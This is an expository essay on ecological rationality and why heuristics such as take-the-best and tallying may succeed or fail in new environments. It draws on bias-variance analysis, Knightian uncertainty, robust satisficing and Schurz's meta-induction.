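# Ecological rationality and reliable reasoning in unprecedented environments

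## How a way of reasoning can suit one environment and fail in another

Ecological rationality is the view that a way of judging or deciding is good or bad only relative to an environment, whose structure it exploits. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the cognitive scientist Peter Todd and their colleagues developed the view from the 1990s onwards, mostly by studying heuristics, which are step-by-step rules for judging or deciding that ignore some of the available information. Ecological rationality competes with the older view that one standard, made up of logic, the probability calculus and the maximisation of expected utility, applies everywhere.

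If a way of reasoning is good because it fits its environment, and people learn about that fit from past success, then its reliability is in doubt wherever the environment is new. Doctors face this problem when they meet an unknown disease, as do investors after a change of regime. Transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would create the same problem on a much larger scale, because people formed their habits of judging technologies, firms and governments in a world without it.

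### Two blades and a contest

Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced bounded rationality (reasoning under limits of time, knowledge and computing power), compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors. One blade is the structure of the task environment and the other is the actor's computational capacity. Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, conclude that nobody can explain how scissors cut by looking at one blade. Simon also thought that regularities in the environment let an organism get by with simpler procedures than a theorist would expect. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, treat this idea as the founding premise of the field.

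People who know little about tennis mostly predict that a player whose name they recognise will beat one whose name they do not. Todd and Gigerenzer report that predictions based on how many of these novices recognised each player were right in 72% of the men's matches at Wimbledon in 2003, compared with 69% for predictions based on the ratings of Wimbledon's own experts. The rule works because people talk about winners, so successful players tend to be famous. It does not help when fame has another source. Chernobyl is famous for reasons unrelated to its size, and few people who know this rely on recognition when they guess its population.

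"Environment" here means more than physical surroundings. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, includes the alternatives, the cues, the criterion and whatever else matters to the person deciding. The environment also includes what the reasoner can know. The same tournament is a different environment for a novice than for a fan who recognises every name and so cannot use recognition to choose between them.

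In an early formulation, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000, *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*) called a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it is adapted to the structure of an environment, but this left open how much adaptation is enough. Henry Brighton and Peter Todd later proposed a comparative definition, which the philosopher Giovanni Dusi adopts in *Reliabilist Epistemology Meets Bounded Rationality*: a method M is ecologically rational in environment E, compared with a rival M′, when M outperforms M′ there on some criterion. The criterion is usually accuracy, but it can also be speed or frugality (how few pieces of information a method needs). Calling a method ecologically rational therefore means little without naming the environment, the rival and the criterion. A method can also meet this definition and still be wrong most of the time, because it only has to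 outperform its rival.

The comparative definition lets researchers replace a vague question about adaptation with a test of which way of reasoning performs better. But they need to know outcomes to score the test, and a new environment has produced few or none.

Coherence, the conformity of beliefs and choices to logic and the axioms of decision theory, looks better suited to a new environment, because a reasoner can check at least a small set of beliefs for consistency without waiting for any outcome. Gigerenzer replies that coherence seems to bring little benefit. He cites a study of 133 economists who considered screening for prostate cancer, in which the coherent ones held no more true beliefs than the incoherent ones. He and two colleagues also searched the literature on intransitive preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). In over 100 studies, they found nobody whom others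 had exploited as a "money pump", trading round the circle at a loss each time. He concedes that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that incoherence is harmless. Regardless of the search, a set of beliefs about a new environment can be perfectly consistent and still entirely false.

### Three rules for the same cues

Much of the research uses a plain task: given two options, decide which one scores higher on some criterion. Dusi's example is to say which of two companies is more creditworthy. The reasoner cannot observe creditworthiness and has to infer it from cues, that is, from observable features such as a company's financial flexibility or the qualifications of its employees. Cues differ in quality, and cue validity measures the difference. Take all the cases in which a cue favours one option over the other, and count the correct inferences, C, and the wrong ones, W. The validity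 is then

v = C / (C + W).

A cue with a validity of 0.5 predicts no better than a coin flip. Since C and W come from a sample of past cases, a measured validity describes the environment the sample came from.

Take-the-best, the heuristic that researchers in this field have probably studied most, uses validities only to put the cues in order. For cues that are either present or absent it runs as follows:

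1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that one option has and the other lacks.
3. Decision: infer that the option with the cue scores higher. If no cue tells the options apart, guess.

Tallying ignores the order too. It counts the cues that favour each option, giving them equal weight, and selects the option with the higher count, or guesses if the counts are level. The same idea works for a single yes-or-no forecast. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, describe Allan Lichtman's "Keys to the White House", thirteen true-or-false questions about the record of the party in power in the United States. The forecast is that the party will win the presidential election if at least eight answers favour it.

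The weighted rule uses the most information. It multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the products and selects the option with the larger sum. The weights may be the cues' validities, as in the version Dusi discusses, or regression estimates. Tallying requires a reasoner to know only which way each cue points, take-the-best also requires the order of the cues, and the weighted rule requires a numerical weight for each cue.

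It may seem that take-the-best must lose something by throwing away every cue after the one that decides. Whether it does depends on how the importance of the cues falls off in the environment. Call the weights non-compensatory if each one exceeds the sum of all the lower ones:

w<sub>j</sub> > w<sub>j+1</sub> + w<sub>j+2</sub> + … + w<sub>m</sub>, for every cue j before the last.

The weights 4, 2, 1 meet this condition, since 4 is more than 2 plus 1, and 2 is more than 1. The weights 4, 3, 2 do not, because 3 plus 2 is more than 4. When the condition holds and a cue separates two options, the cues further down the list cannot reverse the result, even if they all favour the other option. Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that take-the-best, which ignores those remaining cues, makes the same choices as any weighted rule with non-compensatory weights in the same order.

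### Twenty-eight pairs in four worlds

A small case that Hogarth and Karelaia (2003) worked through in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies* shows what happens to fixed rules when the environment changes. Each option has three cues, each present (1) or absent (0), which gives eight possible profiles, from 111 down to 000, and 28 pairs of profiles. The better option in a pair is the one whose present cues have the higher total of true weights. A rule scores one point for each correct choice and half a point when it has to guess.

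The true weights are initially 4, 2 and 1. The first cue separates 16 of the pairs and is right every time, so its validity is 1. The second and third cues also separate 16 pairs each. The second is right in 12 (validity 0.75) and the third in 10 (0.625), so take-the-best searches the cues in that order. The weights then change, while both rules stay the same, including take-the-best's search order.

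| True weights of the three cues | Take-the-best, of 28 | Tallying, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 28 | 24 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 27 | 25 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 20 | 24 |
| −4, 2, 1 | 12 | 14 |

In the original world, take-the-best gets every pair right, as the theorem requires. Tallying loses four points. It loses three by guessing on the six pairs where the counts are equal, and one by choosing 011 over 100. Two cues favour 011 and only one favours 100, but that one is worth 4 and the other two together are worth 3.

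With weights 4, 3 and 2, the same pair comes out the other way, 5 against 4, so take-the-best now gets it wrong and tallying gets it right. Although the environment is no longer non-compensatory, both strategies' results on the other 27 pairs stay the same.

Take-the-best does worse when the weights are 1, 2, 4. Each cue still points in the same direction, but the rule now starts with the least important cue and stops there whenever that cue distinguishes the options. It loses eight points and falls behind tallying, which stays at 24 because it ignores cue order. Hogarth and Karelaia get the same score for take-the-best by keeping the weights fixed and reversing the cue order, and they also report results for the orders in between. Take-the-best scores 26 if only the two least important cues are swapped, and 24, level with tallying, if only the top two are. Its average over all six possible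 orders is slightly below tallying's score, so a reasoner with no idea which cue matters most would do slightly better by tallying.

More information would not have helped, because a weighted rule that kept the weights 4, 2 and 1 would make the same choices as take-the-best in all four worlds. Its results would also fall to 27, 20 and 12.

Changes in the size or order of the weights can reduce accuracy only so far as long as the cues keep their direction. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one option has every cue that the other has and at least one more. All the rules get these pairs right whatever the positive weights are, so such changes can affect only the remaining nine. Hogarth and Karelaia assume throughout that the reasoner knows which way each cue points. Accuracy can fall further if that assumption fails and the most important cue reverses, so that a feature that used to count strongly for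 an option now counts just as strongly against it. With weights of −4, 2 and 1, the correct answer is reversed in nine of the 19 pairs. Tallying then gets 14 of the 28 pairs right, the number expected from guessing, and take-the-best gets fewer.

So both how much is lost and which rule is better depend on the size and kind of the change. Tallying is steady across the first three worlds because it relies only on the direction of the cues, and it fails when that direction no longer holds. The table therefore supports tallying when the order of the cues is in doubt but their direction is not, rather than in unfamiliar conditions generally.

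The example is also simpler than real life because nothing in it is random. When Hogarth and Karelaia added heavy random error to a four-cue version, take-the-best and tallying both fell to about 50% accuracy, and nobody could have told them apart by their results. On 20 real data sets, the main rules were about 20 percentage points less accurate than the error-free analysis predicted, and take-the-best and tallying differed little. Such noise is part of why simple rules can sometimes beat complex ones. It also means that even a reasoner who gets feedback may need a lot of it to find out which rule the environment favours.

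### Three kinds of novelty

In the table, only the relation between cues and outcomes changes. An environment can be new in other ways, and how it is new affects what a reasoner can notice and do.

A rule's accuracy depends partly on the mix of cases it is applied to, so it can change even when the relation between cues and outcomes stays fixed. Hogarth and Karelaia kept the cue weights in the pattern 4, 3, 2 and changed only the mix of options. With one option of each profile, take-the-best is right in 96% of pairs and tallying in 89%. Without the profile 011, the figures are 100% and 91%. They then built a set of sixteen options with six copies of 011 and two of 100, where take-the-best falls to 80% and tallying overtakes it at 83%. The one comparison that take-the-best gets wrong, 100 against 011, now makes up 12 of 120 pairs instead of 1 of 28. Identical options also lower both figures,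 because any rule can only guess between them.

The table shows a case in which the relation between cues and outcomes has changed. The options may look the same as before, but the feature that used to mark the better one has become less important or now marks the worse one.

A way of reasoning can also fail when something happens that nobody had listed as a possible outcome. A lender who compares two companies by their finances and staff leaves out the possibility that the state takes over both, or that their line of business disappears. Reweighting the cues doesn't help, because they were meant to show which company is the better risk, and that is no longer the question that matters.

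A reasoner who keeps track of past cases can notice unfamiliar inputs before seeing any results. A changed relation shows up only in results, and there may be no sign of an unlisted outcome until it happens. Machine-learning researchers call unfamiliar inputs and changed relations "distribution shift" and have a formal theory of it. Real changes often mix all three kinds, and a reasoner seldom knows the proportions while the change is under way.

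### Risk, uncertainty and the size of a world

Economists and statisticians had discussed the problem of unforeseen outcomes long before the work on heuristics. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, either by design, as with a fair die, or from long-run frequencies. Under uncertainty, some outcomes or probabilities are unknown.

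Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian decision theory, made a related distinction in 1954. His theory applies to what he called a small world. Gigerenzer writes this as a pair (S, C), where S is a complete list of mutually exclusive states the world might be in and C is a matching list of consequences. An action assigns a consequence to each state. Given these lists, a person can attach probabilities to the states and values to the consequences, then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Savage's proverb for this was "look before you leap", but he thought it ridiculous to follow the proverb all the way, since that would mean settling now on one detailed policy for one's whole life. He added that nobody could even play chess or plan a picnic this way.

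Chess and the picnic fail to qualify as small worlds for different reasons. All possible chess games could in principle be listed, but there are around 10<sup>120</sup> of them, too many for any human or machine to go through. No complete list exists of what could happen at a picnic, and someone who has allowed for rain and forgotten cutlery may still run into something else. Gigerenzer calls problems like chess intractable and problems like the picnic uncertain; others call the second kind large worlds. He conjectures that the axioms of rational choice have normative force only in small worlds. He presents this as consistent with his reading of Savage, though he finds Savage's axioms clearer than his prose.

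A Bayesian can reply that unknown probabilities need not stop anyone, because people can use their own degrees of belief instead and revise them as evidence comes in. This is a good answer for a reasoner who knows that the weights are one of the four sets in the table but not which one. The reasoner can spread belief over the four sets, work out how each rule would do on average, and choose accordingly. The reply is much weaker when the list of possibilities is incomplete. The reasoner can add an entry called "something else" and give it a probability, but the calculation also requires the outcome of each action in that case, which the reasoner has no way to specify.

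By this standard, all four worlds in the table are small. Anyone who can see the whole table can tell which rule is better in each world, but a reasoner inside one world who learned a rule in another and has no results yet cannot. In their *Précis*, Todd and Gigerenzer offer such a reasoner limited reassurance. They argue that simple rules keep working through some environmental change because important cues are likely to remain important, just as April keeps bringing showers to northern places each year. This fits the step from 4, 2, 1 to 4, 3, 2. In the step to 1, 2, 4, however, the important cue did not remain important, and the reasoner could not have told from the rule itself which step had occurred. When Todd and Gigerenzer surveyed the field some years later, they still considered it an open question how people work out what type of environment they are in, and so which heuristic to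 apply. They had in mind environments that people already live in and get feedback from. If success depends on fit, this leaves the question of what a reasoner can rely on where nobody has yet observed any fit.

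## The case for simple rules in an unstable world

When nobody has yet observed which method suits an environment, the ecological rationality programme advises people to decide by a few cues that are likely to keep working, rather than search for the best option. One reason is that optimisation requires a full list of outcomes, which nobody has under uncertainty. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, gives the introduction of a new product as an example and calls heuristics indispensable in an uncertain world. But the lack of an optimal method does not make a simple one reliable. To argue that simple methods are reliable, Gigerenzer uses a claim about stability and a statistical account of prediction error.

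### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle is that complex algorithms do best in "well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data. He states it in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book published in Behavioral Scientist. He adds that human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. When conditions are uncertain, he recommends simplifying the algorithm, in some cases until it uses only the latest observation.

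In slides from 2021, Gigerenzer wrote that complex models probably predict well in stable situations and simple ones in uncertain, dynamic situations. The notes to El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans* quote him as saying that "AI works well where tomorrow is like yesterday". In The Wall Street Journal's interview *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, he counts chess and Go as stable and the spread of a virus as unstable. To predict the virus, he says, people should identify "the one or two important cues and ignore the rest". He also infers that getting the most out of AI requires making the world more predictable. His article *Psychological AI* (2024) proposes building human heuristics into algorithms for ill-defined situations that can change unexpectedly.

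According to the principle, complex algorithms work best when conditions are stable and data are plentiful, but the two do not always go together. A rare disease may take the same course for centuries while doctors see only a few dozen cases of it. A stock exchange produces millions of prices a day, but the relations among them may last only a month. The principle doesn't cover cases where only one condition holds, so it leaves open whether simple rules then do well or just fail less badly.

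### Bias, variance and noise

The statistical argument starts from an ordinary prediction task. Someone wants to predict a quantity y, such as the temperature on a given day of the year, with a rule fitted to a sample of past days. Let y be the true seasonal value f plus random noise e, which averages zero and has variance σ². The prediction g depends on which days happened to be in the sample, so another sample would have produced another g. Let m be the average prediction over all samples of that size. The error then splits into three parts:

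y − g = (f − m) + (m − g) + e

Now square both sides and average over all samples and all noise. The products of different parts vanish, because f − m is a fixed number, m − g and e both average zero, and the noise on the new day has nothing to do with the sample. Only the squares remain:

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (m − g)² + σ²

These terms are squared bias, variance and noise. Bias is how far the rule's average prediction is from the true value, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Gigerenzer illustrates both with two dartboards. On the first, the darts land close together, slightly to one side of the bull's-eye. On the second, they centre on the bull's-eye but scatter widely around it. A typical dart on the first board may well be closer to the bull's-eye than a typical dart on the second.

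Simple rules can have lower variance because they estimate fewer numbers from the sample, and each estimate can fit noise instead of a real pattern. In ordinary regression with p estimated coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the variance of the fitted values at the observed points averages pσ²/n. With 30 observations, this is 0.10σ² for a quadratic curve (three coefficients) and 0.37σ² for a tenth-degree curve (eleven coefficients). If the true curve is a cubic, the quadratic is biased, while the tenth-degree curve is not. The quadratic is still closer to the true curve at those points, on average, if its squared bias averages less than about 0.27σ².

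In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials of different degrees to noisy samples of 30 temperatures from a fictional place whose true temperature curve was a cubic. Straight lines and quadratics were biased because they could not bend enough to match the true curve. Polynomials of degree three and above had no bias, but their predictions got worse with each added degree. The quadratic predicted better than the tenth-degree polynomial, even though its form was wrong. With real temperatures for London in 2000, each extra degree improved the fit to the sample, but degree-four polynomials best predicted new observations.

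A rule that estimates nothing has no variance. Some managers, for instance, assume that a customer who has bought nothing for nine months will not come back, and they keep that cutoff regardless of the data. Tallying also has no variance if the reasoner already knows which way the cues point. Take-the-best learns only the order of the cues from the sample and ignores how the cues depend on one another.

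### Results on stable data

Gigerenzer and Brighton review a series of tests in which using less information led to better predictions. In 20 prediction tasks, one of them about drop-out rates at Chicago high schools, researchers fitted take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression to part of the data and scored them on the rest. Multiple regression fitted best but predicted worst. Take-the-best predicted best, although it looked up an average of 2.4 cues while the other two methods used 7.7. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that it would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. Earlier work had suggested that tallying can beat regression when the outcome is hard to predict, there are at most ten objects per cue and the cues overlap.

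Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other nonlinear methods at judging which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when up to 40% of the cities were available for training, and fell behind with more. Brighton later pointed out that they had also scored the methods on the training cities, which favours methods that overfit (fit the noise in the sample as well as the pattern). When he scored the methods only on new cities, take-the-best led at every sample size.

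Low variance is of little use to a rule with a large bias, so it matters how much accuracy take-the-best loses by ignoring cues. Özgür Şimşek examined 51 data sets to find how often a rule like take-the-best must agree with a weighted rule that ranks the cues in the same order. The two rules must agree when the weights are non-compensatory, when one option is at least as good on every cue and better on one, or when one option's running total of cues, taken in order, is never behind and is ahead at least once. For example, the profile 101 has running totals of 1, 1 and 2, while 011 has 0, 1 and 2, so both rules prefer 101. Gigerenzer reports that in half the data sets, at least 90% of the comparisons met one of these conditions, and that the figure rose to 97% when Şimşek turned all cues into yes-or-no cues. In such data, take-the-best has about the same bias as the weighted rule.

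A small bias does not guarantee accurate predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a greedier version that keeps re-ranking the remaining cues by how well they do on the cases still undecided. Both methods had to learn the cue order from a sample, whereas in the 28-pair example take-the-best had the correct order from the start. The greedy version predicted better in an artificial environment with non-compensatory, uncorrelated cues, even though take-the-best has no bias there. Take-the-best predicted better in another artificial environment, where all the cues were as closely tied to the outcome as possible but differed in how often they distinguished between options. In both environments, variance accounted for nearly all of the difference. Gigerenzer and Brighton conclude that all inductive methods, including heuristics, "make bets" about the environment.

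### What happens when the truth moves

In all these tests, the training cases and the test cases came from the same population. Gigerenzer calls the estimation problem behind the decomposition a minimal form of uncertainty, because the population is stable and the samples are random. So in his 2021 slides he calls for "out-of-population" tests, which score a method on a different population from the one it learned from. The success of simple rules on held-out data is therefore evidence about small samples, and leaves open whether the argument also applies when the population changes.

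The algebra extends easily. Suppose the reasoner fits a rule in the old environment and the true value then moves from f to f + s. The sample is the same as before, so the variance is too. But the old bias, b = f − m, becomes f + s − m, which is s + b:

expected squared error after the change = (s + b)² + variance + noise

For example, a simple rule might have a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a complex rule has no bias and a variance of 8. The noise is the same for both, so it can be left out.

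| | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2² + 1 = 5 | 0² + 8 = 8 |
| The truth moves up by 3 | (3 + 2)² + 1 = 26 | 3² + 8 = 17 |
| The truth moves down by 3 | (−3 + 2)² + 1 = 2 | (−3)² + 8 = 17 |

The simple rule's variance stays 7 lower than its rival's however far the truth shifts. Its existing bias adds to the error from an upward shift and offsets part of the error from a downward one, so the rule can end up far worse or far better than its rival. In this example, it remains more accurate unless the truth moves up by more than 0.75.

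A defender of simple rules can point out that a reasoner in a new environment often has no idea which way things will move. If up and down are equally likely, the average error after a shift of 3 is 14 for the simple rule and 17 for the complex rule, the same difference as before the shift. The difference stays at 3 for a shift of any size, but it matters less as the shift grows. After a shift of 10, the average errors are 105 and 108, and both rules are useless for most purposes.

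A change may also add to a forecaster's existing bias or offset it, depending on the direction of the change. Someone who always predicts that a growing quantity will stay at its current level guesses too low. If growth speeds up, the errors get larger. If growth stalls, the forecasts become more accurate even though the forecaster's method hasn't improved.

More data from the old environment therefore helps with the problem of small samples but not with changed relations. With an unlimited sample, the complex rule's variance would fall to zero, but its error after the shift would still be 9, down from 17. Tallying had no variance in the 28-pair example, yet a reversed cue still reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing.

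Change does produce small samples, though, and this helps Gigerenzer's case. Once a relation has changed, only the observations made since then show what it is now, and at first there are very few of them. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a fixed level with noise variance σ², and the level jumps by s. Someone who predicts the next value from the average of n old observations has an expected squared error of s² + σ²/n + σ². Someone who just repeats the latest value, observed after the jump, has an error of 2σ². Repeating the latest value is better when

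s² > σ²(1 − 1/n),

or roughly when the jump is larger than the usual fluctuation. Gigerenzer and three colleagues used a recency rule of this kind to predict flu-related visits to doctors. But the rule needs at least one result from the new environment. Before there is one, low variance does not protect anyone from a shift, and the case for simple rules depends on whether the cues they use still work.

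### Heuristics as extreme priors

Some critics deny that ignoring information ever helps in itself. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, the beliefs held before seeing the data, and updates it as data come in. Parpart, Jones and Love proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018) that tallying and take-the-best are limiting cases of Bayesian inference, reached as the prior becomes infinitely strong.

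The proof for tallying builds on ridge regression, a method that chooses the cue weights w to minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights).

With θ = 0 this is ordinary regression, and a larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. The penalty is equivalent to a prior belief that the weights lie around zero with a standard deviation η, where θ = σ²/η². Parpart and colleagues also assume that the reasoner knows each cue's direction, so no weight can have the wrong sign. As η shrinks, the data have less influence, until every weight has the same expected size, η√(2/π). Only the relative sizes of the weights matter when comparing two options, so the rule then just counts cues. A second model, with a prior that suppresses only information about how the cues vary together, becomes take-the-best as its prior strengthens.

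Models with priors of moderate strength fall between ordinary regression and the heuristics. Parpart and colleagues tested models across this range on the 20 data sets that had made the heuristics famous, mostly with training samples of 10, 20 and 115 comparisons. An intermediate model did best on every data set. When the reasoner already knew the direction of each cue, even regression beat tallying. On house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100. Parpart and colleagues conclude that down-weighting information is better than discarding it, and that heuristics do well because their priors resemble the actual environment rather than because they are simple.

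This is a strong objection to the slogan that less is more. It is a weaker objection to ecological rationality, which also holds that success depends on fit. Parpart and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate models may be too hard for a brain to compute, in which case heuristics could be a sensible approximation. A reasoner would also have to choose the strength of the prior beforehand, whereas in the experiments the best strength was known only after the test cases were scored. With little relevant data, the reasoner could easily choose badly.

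For a new environment, however, the objection means that a reasoner should ask which of a rule's built-in assumptions still hold, rather than how simple the rule is. Tallying assumes that all cues matter equally, and no amount of data can correct that assumption. This is an advantage when the old data would mislead and the directions of the cues still hold, but it becomes a handicap once results start to arrive. If a cue has reversed, a model with a moderate prior can at least reduce that cue's weight to almost nothing, while tallying continues to count it.

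*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) defends the heuristics within the Bayesian framework. It treats the precision (strength) of the prior as uncertain too, and derives heuristics as the optimal form of inference when this uncertainty is high. Under certain conditions, less-is-more effects then follow mathematically. But the derivation represents doubt about the prior as a random variable, and someone has to choose its distribution before knowing what the new environment is like.

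### Models with more parameters than data

Research on very large models challenges the other side of the argument, the link between complexity and variance. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, reviews evidence that prediction error can rise as a model gets more parameters and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. In the paper's illustration, the true function is again a cubic. Polynomials of degree one and twenty predict badly, while those of degree three and one thousand predict well.

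The reason, roughly, is that when a curve has just enough coefficients to pass through every observation, only one such curve exists, and it tends to swing wildly between the points. With a thousand coefficients, countless curves pass through all the points, and common fitting procedures tend to pick a smooth one. Researchers call this implicit regularisation because nobody wrote a preference for smoothness into the model. As the number of parameters grows, bias keeps falling, while variance rises and then falls.

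The bias-variance decomposition is an algebraic identity, so double descent does not affect it. But double descent shows that a model with many adjustable parts need not have high variance. The formula pσ²/n holds for ordinary regression with no more coefficients than observations, and it does not cover a polynomial of degree one thousand fitted to a small sample. Double descent therefore removes one general reason to expect a large model to do badly with limited data, which weakens the stable-world principle where the world is stable but data are few.

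It doesn't make large models safe when the environment changes. Picking a smooth curve also assumes something about the environment, and most of the evidence for the models' accuracy comes from new cases from the same source. Dubova and colleagues leave open how well such models generalise to "entirely new settings". Even a model with no bias and no variance would have an error of 9 after the shift of 3 in the table.

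They argue more broadly that simplicity helps when the simplifying assumptions are reliable and hurts when they are wrong, which is close to what the algebra suggests. If most untested drugs have no effect, it is reasonable for a researcher to start by assuming that a new one has none. The equally simple assumption that aspirin has no side effects would be a mistake, because aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways. They also note that there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending or the future of fragile families better than models with a few important variables. In these cases, people can use what they know about the domain to judge whether a simple assumption is reasonable, but in a new environment that knowledge may be missing or out of date.

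### Deciding without a forecast

People often have to act without a forecast they can trust, and simple rules have a separate defence for such cases. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) consider everyday decisions whose effects on the distant future may be large but unforeseeable. A person's choice of route to work might, through a long series of accidents, affect who is alive in two hundred years. If such effects outweigh everything the person can foresee, there may be no basis for choosing at all, which Thorstad and Mogensen call the Problem of Decision Paralysis. Their Problem of Decision-Making Demandingness is that deciding becomes absurdly laborious if people have to investigate these effects before every small choice.

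Their solution is to distinguish substantive rationality, whether the chosen option is the right one, from procedural rationality, whether the person decided in a reasonable way. Someone who cannot tell which option is right may still decide reasonably by using a heuristic that leaves out the distant effects. Which heuristic is reasonable depends on the decision problem, so how to select one remains an open question.

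*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* challenges the idea that simple rules cope well with what nobody foresees. It discusses the claim that following common-sense morality often leads to unexpectedly good outcomes, and questions whether this would hold over the very long term even if it is true of outcomes people have observed. The same doubt arises in any new environment, since a rule's record of coping with surprises comes from old ones. Thorstad and Mogensen can accept much of this when someone is choosing a route to work, because that person has nothing better to go on. The doubt is harder to accept when a government has years to prepare, because saving effort is then a poor reason for leaving out what may matter most.

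Robust satisficing is usually used for decisions of that size. "Satisficing" is Simon's word for choosing an option that is good enough. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) recommend asking what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. They propose this as a replacement for maximising expected utility when uncertainty makes that aim unrealistic. The method needs only a list of scenarios and a way to tell how each option would do in them, not past success or a single best forecast.

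Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, assess robust satisficing as it appears in Robust Decision-Making, a set of tools that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for deep uncertainty, where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities. Their introduction lists nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology and AI among the threats that call for long-term decisions under such uncertainty. They look to decision theory and voting theory for reasons to accept robust satisficing, and use those reasons to choose between formulations of it. They also discuss two challenges.

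One objection is that robustness may appeal to people only because they are implicitly using probabilities. Suppose a city wants to avoid water rationing and can either build a reservoir or repair its leaking pipes. The planners list three futures: fast population growth, a long drought and a budget crisis. The reservoir prevents rationing only under fast growth, because it runs low in a drought and stays unfinished in a budget crisis. Repairs prevent rationing in the drought and the budget crisis, but cannot keep up with fast growth. Repairs therefore seem more robust, since they succeed in two futures and the reservoir in one. Then a colleague splits fast growth into growth from births, from migration and from new industry. Now the reservoir succeeds in three futures out of five and repairs in two, although nothing about the city has changed.

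If each future is treated as a voter who approves every option that does well enough in it, the colleague has given fast growth two extra votes. The planners could reasonably object that the three kinds of growth together are no more likely than the drought, but that is a claim about probabilities, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Without that objection, the result depends on how finely the list was arbitrarily divided.

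Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a concern for robustness should lead anyone to satisfice. If two plans are good enough in exactly the same futures, but one does much better in all of them, a rule that only counts those futures treats the plans as equal. An optimising rule could take robustness into account and still prefer the better plan. The version that Schwartz and colleagues propose already optimises in part, since it maximises the range of circumstances in which the outcome is good enough, and satisfices only about the outcome itself.

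A better way of counting or a different threshold would not help the planners decide which futures to put on the list. They know from experience that rainfall, population and budgets affect a city's water, so they can vary these over wide ranges. But if a new industrial chemical makes the whole river undrinkable, the reservoir and the repaired pipes will both fail, and neither plan's score will have reflected that possibility.

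## The case for learning from results which rules to trust

A reasoner who does not know which rule suits a new environment can run several rules side by side, record how well each does, and shift trust towards the more successful ones. The reasoner needs results to compare, but does not need to know in advance which cues will keep working or to list the possible futures. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has made this idea precise, partly because he thinks ecological rationality needs it.

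### Choosing a rule when the environment is hidden

Todd and Gigerenzer list the kind of environment in which people should use each of their heuristics. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, finds the list hard to apply. According to the list, people should rely on recognition when its validity is above 0.5, but they can usually learn a validity only after seeing the outcomes. The condition is also too weak, since anyone who has a better rule should use that one. For take-the-best, the condition is that cues overlap heavily and differ widely in validity. Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn built environments in which weighted rules did better than take-the-best although the cues overlapped, and others in which take-the-best did better although the cues did not overlap.

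Suppose someone completed the list, so that it named the best method for every type of environment. "Identify the environment, then use the method listed for it" would then be the best method everywhere, which contradicts ecological rationality's claim that no such method exists. For prediction, at least, that claim is correct. For any fixed method of predicting whether tomorrow will be wet or dry, there is a possible sequence of days on which it is always wrong and some other method is always right. So nobody can complete the list. But without a list, researchers in the programme cannot tell people how to choose a heuristic when their environment changes, or explain why people often choose well. Schurz calls this a dilemma for ecological rationality.

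A defender can reply that a partial list is enough, and Schurz accepts that selection rules only have to cover a large class of environments. But he worries that the features these rules refer to are often hidden, as are changes in them. In the 28-pair example, "use take-the-best when the weights fall off steeply" is sound advice, but a reasoner inside one of the four worlds could not see the weights. A partial list is also most likely to have gaps for environments that nobody has encountered yet.

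Logic and probability theory do not fill those gaps, because coherent beliefs can still be false. Schurz concludes that people in changing environments need a method for learning which of their other methods work.

### Copying the leader

Schurz and Thorn study this kind of learning in "prediction games". Their paper *Attractivity Weighting* describes a version in which each method predicts the next event with a number between 0 and 1, and then everyone finds out what happened. If 1 stands for rain and 0 for a dry day, a prediction of 0.7 might express a 70% chance of rain. The score is 1 minus the distance between prediction and event, so this prediction scores 0.7 if it rains and 0.3 if it stays dry. The game puts no restriction on the events, so their pattern may change at any time.

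Object methods make predictions without reference to other methods. Meta-methods base their predictions on what the object methods predict and how each has scored so far. Schurz uses the term "meta-induction" for predicting by weighting the available methods according to their observed success.

Its simplest form is to imitate the best, by copying whichever object method has the highest average score so far. This works well if one method eventually takes the lead for good. Thorn and Schurz (2012) show in *Meta-Induction and the Wisdom of Crowds* that if this happens in round w, the imitator's average score after n rounds is at most w/n below the leader's. For example, if the lasting lead begins in round 50, the imitator's average after 1,000 rounds is at most 0.05 below the leader's.

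If the lead keeps changing, imitation can fail completely. Suppose the only object methods are "always rain" and "always dry", and the weather alternates between dry and rainy days, starting with a dry one. The imitator copies "always rain" whenever the scores are level, so it is wrong on the first day. That puts "always dry" ahead, so the imitator copies it on the second day, and it rains. The scores are then level again, and the cycle repeats. The imitator is wrong every day, even though each object method is right half the time.

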